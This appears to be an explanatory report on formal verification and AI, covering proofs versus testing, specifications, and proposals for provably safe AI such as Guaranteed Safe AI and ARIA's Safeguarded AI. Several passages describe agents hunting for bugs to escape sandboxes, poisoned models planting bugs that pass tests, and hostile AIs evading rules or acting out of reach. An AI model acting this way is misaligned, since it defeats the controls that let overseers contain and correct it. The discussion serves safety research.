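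The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a library, and a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. The project also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so fuzzing with only small files would never trigger it. The guarantees cover only the stated properties, which do not require a library to decode images correctly, and they apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux.

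### Whether testing is better value

Wilson thinks testing often gives better value than proof. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more flaws in the code. Inc. Russia doesn't say how many flaws there were, how serious they were or whether they were in the code the proofs covered, which weakens this evidence. In the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, most of the bugs were outside the code the proofs covered.

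Wilson makes a better case in the podcast. Antithesis runs a customer's whole system in a simulation, adds faults such as lost messages, and can replay any failure exactly. He says this finds many bugs even when the customer has specified very little, because small errors in a program tend to grow into obvious ones. Corrupted memory, for instance, might lead to a crash, an endless loop or garbage in a reply, and a test for any of these might reveal it. A proof would find only violations of properties somebody had written down, and would take longer to set up.

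Minsky replies with an example from his own business. A trading system might never crash but still place larger orders than it should. Random testing won't reveal this unless somebody has specified how large the orders should be.

AI is making testing cheaper too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that reads code, guesses which properties should hold and tests them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them rated high severity. A company deciding whether to pay for a proof should therefore compare its cost with the current cost of testing.

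The company should also count only the losses that the proof would prevent and testing would not. Suppose that after thorough testing a program has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure, and that a proof would eliminate 80% of that risk. If a failure would cost $10 million, the proof is worth up to $80,000 a year. If a failure would cost $100,000, the proof is worth up to $800 a year, which might not cover the cost of having someone read the specification.

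Galois, a formal verification company, says in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that finding bugs faster isn't a solution. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* gives this some support, quoting Anthropic's view that flaws are now relatively easy to find and difficult to fix. A failed proof doesn't fix anything either. The main advantage of a proof is that once it is complete, developers can stop looking for the kind of faults it covers. In the project with Theorem, Claude repaired bugs and then proved the new versions correct.

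Wilson says some problems call for proof, while others, such as checking a function with a single 32-bit argument, call for exhaustive testing.

### A slow program as the specification

Most organisations have never written down exactly what their software should do. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University says that for some code this can't be done. Still, people often know parts of a specification without realising it. Wilson reports that customers look terrified when he asks them for the properties of their system, but answer easily when he asks whether two users should ever be able to overwrite each other's data.

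De Moura suggests a shortcut for the rest. An inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. Suppose a company uses rules to decide which files its AI agents may read. A request succeeds if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. In Lean, the slow program is almost a transcription of that sentence:

```
def allowed (rules : List Rule) (r : Request) : Bool :=
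  rules.any (fun x => x.permits r) &&
  !rules.any (fun x => x.forbids r)
```

Here `any` checks whether at least one rule in the list meets the condition, `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not". With 100,000 rules, this program may read the whole list for every request. A faster program could file each rule under the name of the agent it concerns and look only at the relevant ones. The theorem to prove is that the two always agree:

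```
theorem fast_correct (rules : List Rule) (r : Request) :
    fastAllowed (index rules) r = allowed rules r
```

Suppose one rule permits agent 7 to read everything in a project folder, and another forbids everyone from reading the folder's passwords. If agent 7 requests the passwords, the slow program finds both rules and denies the request. A fast program that looks only under "agent 7" finds just the first rule and allows it. Tests in which every rule names a particular agent would miss this bug, but nobody could prove the theorem without fixing it first.

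Amazon's Lean model of Cedar has the same role, although Amazon tests the fast version against it instead of proving that the two match. The method works well for access rules, compression and arithmetic, where a simple version exists. It doesn't work for a social network's news feed, because nobody can write a slow program that obviously picks the right posts. It needs adjusting when several answers are acceptable. For example, a search engine may list two equally relevant pages in either order, so requiring an exact match with the slow program would rule out good code.

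The slow program can also contain mistakes, or correctly do something other than what was intended. If an administrator forgets the rule about passwords, both programs will give passwords to agent 7, and the theorem will still be true. Something like this happened in April 2026, when an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Runtime Verification, which sells verification and security audits, says the contract that released the money "did exactly what it was designed to do".

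In *AI is making software harder to secure*, Runtime Verification argues that writing a specification helps prevent such losses because the writers have to name everyone the system trusts. That is plausible, but someone still has to notice that the trust is misplaced. Metz, a New York Times reporter, similarly argues that designers of verified applications can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them.

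### When AI writes the specification

An organisation that can't write a specification could ask an AI to do it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that this may give developers a false sense of security.

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a program that deletes accounts unused for a year. The agent misunderstands and writes a specification for deleting accounts created more than a year ago, then writes matching code and proves that it meets the specification. The proof is valid, but the program deletes the accounts of long-standing customers who still use them. De Moura says that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share a wrong assumption. Likewise, a proof doesn't reveal a wrong assumption shared by the specification and the code, which can happen when the same agent writes both.

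It is unclear how often this would happen. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. But those problems are small functions with written descriptions, and in the test by Vempaty and colleagues, most of the programs that Dafny accepted had no postcondition. Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate specifications into ordinary language for people to review, and he thinks the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable. But an agent that misread the request might misread its own specification in the same way, so a different system should translate it.

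Somebody could also check the specification with a few examples, such as by asking whether an account that its owner opened two years ago and used yesterday would be deleted under it. This takes a minute and doesn't require reading any Lean. Andronick and Klein's warning is a good reason not to leave specifications entirely to AI, but it isn't an objection to letting AI write proofs.

### Software that contains an AI

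Companies often run agents in a sandbox, restrict which files and accounts they can use, and monitor what they do. The programs that enforce these limits are mostly ordinary software, and the argument for proving them correct is stronger than for most code. A customer who comes across a rare bug usually reports it or gives up, whereas an agent trying to get around a restriction may search for one deliberately. AI models have already proved good at finding flaws in Firefox and Linux. De Moura adds that an attacker who interferes with a model's training could make it plant bugs designed to pass the known tests. This is one reason he wants the checker to come from someone other than the AI's supplier.

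The specifications are also relatively clear. One requirement for a sandbox is that the agent can't change memory outside the sandbox. seL4's integrity proof covers a property of this kind, and the attackers who tested the Little Bird helicopter couldn't break out of the program they started in. For access control, the theorem above could serve as the specification. For a monitor, engineers could prove that no command runs until the monitor has recorded and approved it.

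They couldn't use the same method to prove that the monitor approves only harmless commands. If the monitor uses a language model to classify commands, the proof runs into all the problems of proving things about large networks. If it uses fixed rules, somebody has to choose them, and de Moura says that a specification for an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic". A verified sandbox also doesn't help if an administrator gives the agent a password to something outside it.

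### Who gains from the argument

Many of the people in this debate have a financial stake in it. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports on a start-up that builds its tools on Lean and hasn't named its investors. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, announced that he had joined the company as "Chief Lean Officer" while keeping his job at the non-profit that develops Lean (Ullrich, 2026). The Indian Express reports valuations of $1.6 billion for Axiom and $1.45 billion for Harmonic, two companies that hope to verify code with AI. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the 180 million lines of proof.

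On the other side, Antithesis (2026) says it raised $105 million in a round led by Jane Street, which is also its customer and produces the podcast on which Wilson appeared. His claims deserve the same caution as de Moura's. Both sides are more convincing when they speak against their own interest, as Wilson does when he says some problems need proof. It is less clear whether Andronick and Klein's warning goes against theirs. They earn their living from verification, but their kind is done by experts, and AI-written specifications would compete with it.

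### Where a proof is worth having

The argument is strongest for software that is critical, clearly specified and stable. Cryptographic libraries, file formats, compilers and the core of a sandbox meet all three conditions. Stability matters because each change may break the proof. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has to be conservative about updating a cryptographic library it verified, because the checks take so long. AI may make stability less important. In a presentation by Lean (2026), Son Ho of Microsoft's SymCrypt team says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

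The argument for verification is weak when the software is a prototype, a news feed or an internal tool that a team will replace next month. Nobody can say precisely what such software should do, or the requirements change every week, and most of its failures do little harm. Testing is usually the better choice, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Many products contain both kinds of software, and a company can treat them differently. Rust programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler can't check, such as using raw pointers. According to the same presentation, these parts account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. A team at Google is building a tool called Anneal that lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments beside unsafe code and prove that the code meets them. They can then rely on the compiler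 and tests for the rest of the program.

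## Arguments for proving that an AI system will act safely

A verified sandbox can limit what an AI does, but it doesn't show that the AI's decisions are safe. MIRI wanted proofs about the AI itself. Its researchers thought an advanced AI might rewrite its own code, perhaps thousands of times, and that a small error in any rewrite could change the AI's goals.

### Ten thousand rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has an independent 99.99% chance of preserving the AI's goals. The chance that ten thousand rewrites all preserve them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Testing each new version more thoroughly would raise the odds, but the total risk would still grow with each rewrite.

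MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2005 that proofs avoid this problem. If a logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps can't fail independently of one another. His model was processor design, where people can choose the intermediate lemmas of a correctness proof and a machine can check the result, though no known algorithm can find the whole proof unaided. He hoped that an AI as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same when it rewrote itself.

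This is a good argument about proofs if the checker is reliable. However, all ten thousand rewrites share one specification, so if it describes the wrong goal, the AI will preserve that goal through every rewrite.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, qualified the case for proofs in 2013 in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an essay to which he added Yudkowsky's argument in a note the next year. Nobody can be certain that a specification captures everything that matters, or that a proof contains no mistakes. He took his examples from cryptography:

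- In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also factor large numbers. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard.
- Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message could break Rabin's system much more easily. The security requirements hadn't allowed for this.
- A team published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and another team broke it in 2009. The four-page proof contained an error.

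A proof assistant would probably have caught the error in the signature scheme's proof, but it would have accepted Rabin's proof, which was valid for the limited claim it made. Muehlhauser expected specifications to be an even bigger problem for AI than for cryptography, because specifying "friendliness" requires a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely won't. The first claim follows from his examples, but the essay doesn't show that every other method fails, which the second claim requires. He also thought that Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not about its effects on the physical world, and suggested that engineers might verify only a top layer that controls the rest.

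### Löb's theorem

Even a proof about internal structure faces a logical obstacle if the AI has to trust its successors. Suppose an AI will switch to a new version of itself only if it can prove that all the new version's actions will be safe. The new version will act only after proving, in the same logic, that the action is safe. The old version can't foresee all those proofs, so it needs a general rule that whatever this logic proves is true.

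Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out. Write □P for "P has a proof in this logic". For any consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that the logic can prove "if □P, then P" only when it can already prove P. To see why, we can use a standard technique to construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P":

```
1.  L ↔ (□L → P)     how we built L
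2.  □L → □P          see below
3.  □P → P           the rule the AI wants
4.  □L → P           from 2 and 3
5.  L                from 1 and 4
6.  □L               because lines 1 to 5 prove L
7.  P                from 4 and 6
```

For line 2, suppose L has a proof. By line 1, "if □L, then P" also has a proof. So does □L, because the proof of L can be checked within the logic. Together, these give a proof of P.

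The argument works for any statement P. A logic with the general rule therefore proves that 0 = 1, and it also proves that opening a particular valve is safe, regardless of what the valve does. So the AI's logic cannot include the general rule and be consistent.

One way around this is for the old version to use a stronger logic, which can prove that the new version's logic is sound. But each version must then use a weaker logic than the one before, so an AI that will rewrite itself ten thousand times must start with a logic at least ten thousand levels above its last one. Yudkowsky's comparison applies to a long proof within one logic, not to a long chain of AIs that rely on each other's proofs.

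In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of the stronger-logic approach in HOL4, the proof assistant behind CakeML. Their tool lets a user go from "HOL proves P" to P itself if the user accepts one extra assumption, that a certain extremely large infinite set exists. With that assumption, they built a model of HOL inside HOL in which everything HOL proves is true, and showed how to carry the result back to the ordinary meaning of P. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the proofs being trusted can't use the extra assumption. With an infinite series of such assumptions, the method extends to a technique intended for systems that replace themselves, but no AI has used the method to rewrite itself.

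Löb's theorem is an obstacle when an AI has to approve a successor whose reasoning it can't work through in advance. It doesn't prevent an AI from replacing part of its code with a faster version after proving that the two always give the same result, because this doesn't require trusting any future proofs. CakeML's compiler can likewise be proved correct and run on itself without the general rule that whatever can be proved is true.

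### Machines that run only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can control an AI far more intelligent than themselves by refusing to let it do anything without a proof of safety. A program outside the AI checks the proofs, so the AI doesn't have to trust itself. However intelligent the AI is, it can't prove a false statement in a sound logic, and the checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one with 300 lines of Python.

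The proposal has three main parts. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. Provable contracts would extend these checks to physical actions. For example, a drone would take off only after its hardware had checked that the flight met stated rules. Other contracts would govern who could change those rules.

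Tegmark and Omohundro say that provable systems could stop a terrorist group at every stage of a plan to design a virus with an AI, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. The design program wouldn't produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA, and the drones wouldn't fly. They compare this approach to drug regulation, where a company has to show that a product is safe before selling it, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

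They expect the programs running on this hardware will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would learn knowledge and algorithms, and other AI tools would convert these into ordinary code with proofs. That would avoid the limits on how large a network can be verified, but it depends on a conversion that nobody has managed for a large model. Even for the tiny networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the explanations of how the networks worked were incomplete.

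The plan also leaves people to write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They are right, but that specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password. They also say that anyone who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should impose those requirements. A specification for "never lies" would have to define what the AI believes and what its listeners will take it to mean. Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify complex requirements in favour of easier problems such as computer security.

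### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others described a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

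The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose a machine is 1 degree above its normal temperature and will catch fire if it reaches 21 degrees above. Each minute, an AI controller cools it by 1 degree with probability 2/3; otherwise it warms by 1 degree. The danger is over once the machine returns to its normal temperature. These assumptions are the world model. The specification is that the chance of a fire must be below one in a million, however long the machine takes to cool or catch fire.

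A proof can use a score that measures how close the machine is to catching fire:

```
score(x)  = 2^x / 2^21

average score after one minute
          = 1/3 × score(x + 1) + 2/3 × score(x − 1)
          = 2/3 × score(x)     + 1/3 × score(x)
          = score(x)
```

The average score never rises, and a machine on fire has a score of 1, so the chance of a fire can't be more than the score at the start, which is 2/2²¹, or 1 in 1,048,576. Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but an AI could search for one and a small program could check the algebra.

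Suppose the cooling pump wears out and the machine becomes as likely to warm as to cool. The chance of a fire is then 1 in 21, about 50,000 times the proved limit. The proof is still valid, but the world model no longer describes the machine.

An overall limit on the chance of harm has to include the chance that the model is wrong. If the proof limits harm to one in a million given the world model, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something decisive, then:

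```
chance of harm  ≤  0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001
                ≈  0.010001
```

The total is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the theorem. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of an omission would halve it. This limit assumes that every decisive omission leads to harm, which is too pessimistic for an ordinary machine but less so if a hostile AI is looking for whatever the model left out. The 1% is also somebody's judgement, and it can't be derived from a proof about the model.

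Engineers can reduce the problem by making the model allow for more possibilities. In the example, they could let the chance of warming be anything up to 40%. The same kind of proof still works, using powers of 1.5 instead of 2, but the limit rises to 1.5⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. The broader model is more likely to include what actually happens, but the guarantee is weaker. A model that allowed for everything that could conceivably go wrong would usually provide no guarantee.

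### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson raised several objections to such proposals in 2024, and Omohundro answered him. Dickson's first objection is that we won't get strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world, only about rough approximations of that world over short periods. A proof works on symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of rules that a prover could use.

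Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models. Bridges built to engineers' design rules often last for centuries. If an AI designed a bridge, Lean could check that the design followed those rules, and anyone could rerun the check without trusting the designer.

The point about physics doesn't really answer Dickson. Even if the fundamental equations are complete, nobody can use them to calculate how a bridge or a cell behaves, so engineers rely on approximations they have tested in particular conditions. The point about bridges is better, but another critic noted that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI with the opposite goal could search for a design that followed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules wouldn't withstand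 powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a stated class of them, which would require someone to describe that class correctly.

Dickson's second objection is that even a perfect set of rules predicts nothing without accurate data about the starting conditions, which is hard to collect and keep up to date. The argument that followed turned to a container ship that lost power in March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A critic asked how anyone could have proved that the ship wouldn't lose power. A proof at the level of atoms would be hopeless, while a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial because such diagrams leave out power supply failures.

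Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but said they could put limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do. He added that secure records could show where each part came from and who had maintained it. Such records might well have helped, but they would only be as good as the inspections behind them. Another critic pointed out that disasters often start with managers who cut corners or crews who ignore the manual, rather than with the design.

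Third, Dickson doubts that AI will make formal verification much more powerful soon enough to help. Omohundro predicted rapid progress, citing experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026. The evidence has favoured Omohundro on this point. AI agents have since proved properties of Signal's machine code and nearly solved several verification benchmarks. But that progress was in finding proofs, and the benchmarks give little evidence about whether an AI can build an accurate model of a power grid or a cell.

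His last objection is that customers can't easily check whether a proof about a physical system applies to the one they have. They can recheck a proof about a program on a laptop, but a proof about a robot is useful only if the robot in the warehouse matches the one in the proof, and checking that takes a physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is the secure hardware, which would check signatures and proofs on the spot. An inspection would still be needed at the factory that makes the hardware.

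### Secure against attack, harmless to others

Another critic in the same debate supports proof-carrying code but thinks it can't show that a program is harmless. Proving that a program is secure means proving that it keeps doing what it should, whatever inputs an attacker sends. Such a proof can be difficult, but the theorem concerns only the program and the machine it runs on.

To also prove that the program won't damage any other system, we would need a model of every system it could reach, including any bugs nobody knows about. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger such a bug in an old database server on the internet. We could ban the program from sending anything, but then it would be useless. Proving that a strand of DNA is safe would similarly require a model of human biology.

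Omohundro's answer is to protect the server instead. If the database, the network and the DNA laboratory all have proofs of their own security, nobody needs to prove that the AI is harmless to them. He says that deciding which DNA sequences are safe was never among the first uses he intended, although the 2023 paper did describe a design program that would need a proof of such safety. This narrower plan is much more realistic because it consists of many proofs of the kind that engineers have already produced for seL4 and cryptographic libraries. Bug hunts can test each proof, especially in the parts of the trusted base where they have found most faults.

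But verification protects only what somebody has verified. Omohundro also wants social systems that can't be manipulated, but there is no specification for a person who can't be tricked into handing over a password. When a critic suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere out of reach, Omohundro accepted that this could be a huge problem and said the greatest danger would come in the years before verified infrastructure was everywhere.

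### Logic and the world

Some of these disagreements are about logic, and mathematics can in principle settle them. One concerns Löb's theorem. Another is the objection that no procedure can verify every program. Omohundro rightly replies that engineers don't need to verify every program, because they can design theirs to be verifiable.

However, he overstates the case when he argues that every safe system has a proof of its safety. He relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. But a system can be safe in the real world even if the statement that it is safe is false in some of those structures. For example, a machine could search for a proof of 0 = 1 in some logic and open a valve if it finds one. If the logic is consistent, the valve never opens, but by Gödel's second incompleteness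 theorem the logic can't prove this. Few engineers would build such a machine, so the mistake barely weakens the proposal.

Most of Dickson's objections are about whether people can model the world well enough, and no theorem can settle that. Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to a model. Omohundro thinks good models exist, or soon will, for most of what needs protecting, while Dickson thinks the most serious threats involve the parts of the world we model worst. The answer may differ for a firewall, a power grid and an epidemic, so the best way to find out is to try to build systems with proven guarantees for each.

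### ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to do this with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was Dalrymple, the 2024 framework's lead author. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023), Dalrymple wrote that people would eventually be able to build models that they could check and that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. But he allowed that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He proposed instead using such an AI to write specifications for particular tasks, and then to find solutions that came with certificates.

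ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI act in a field such as energy or health care only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It intended a successful demonstration to help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. ARIA divided the work into three areas, two of which have since changed completely.

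| Area | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop the AI | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, transport, health care, supply chains and other physical systems | Mainly cybersecurity |

ARIA cut the machine-learning area first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple says that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought companies would soon develop most of the abilities the programme needed anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams applying for the £18 million, ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they did.

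ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. Nine teams were working on the first phase in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They could finish their projects as planned, but no larger projects would follow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show companies a safer way to release powerful AI than through a general chat service. This made sense only if companies might hold back their riskiest models, and ARIA concluded that events had already shown they would not.

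Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would no longer try to show that powerful AI should act only behind a gatekeeper, and would instead use AI to verify the software and hardware that other AI might attack. This is close to Omohundro's narrower plan.

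Dalrymple's first suggestion for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections used to have dedicated wires but now run over the internet. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects and is accepting further proposals. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the terms on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams will work in eight-week cycles and state which attackers their proofs cover, and a separate team will attack each finished system, which is a better test than most verified software has had. ARIA (2026) acknowledges that attackers will still have routes other than software, but expects that closing some routes will let defenders concentrate on the rest.

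So far the programme has produced more theory than guaranteed systems. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, seven of them finished. Together they are supposed to produce one dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One project, at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, the method in the overheating example. Others study how to represent uncertainty when nobody knows the right probabilities.

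The most concrete result from the physical applications is in the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in that industry, built a library and mathematical models of their supply chains, and is now working with companies on products. ARIA has not reported that any AI has run such a supply chain with a proved limit on harm, and it has cancelled the grant for the AI that its gatekeeper would have needed.

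ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, and it still stands by the beliefs that Dalrymple set out in 2023, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But the programme now won't test the larger claim in the way it first planned. Success with firewalls and Android code would be further evidence that AI can help prove software secure, but it wouldn't show much about whether anyone can model an epidemic or an economy well enough to prove that an AI's advice is safe.

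Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in 2027. For scientific models, such as climate models, she suggests that the aim may have to change from proving them correct to checking that they are consistent. She adds that although the tools are designed so that nobody has to trust an AI blindly, how much useful work people can get from AI agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. ARIA is therefore watching whether it can expect leading models to remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
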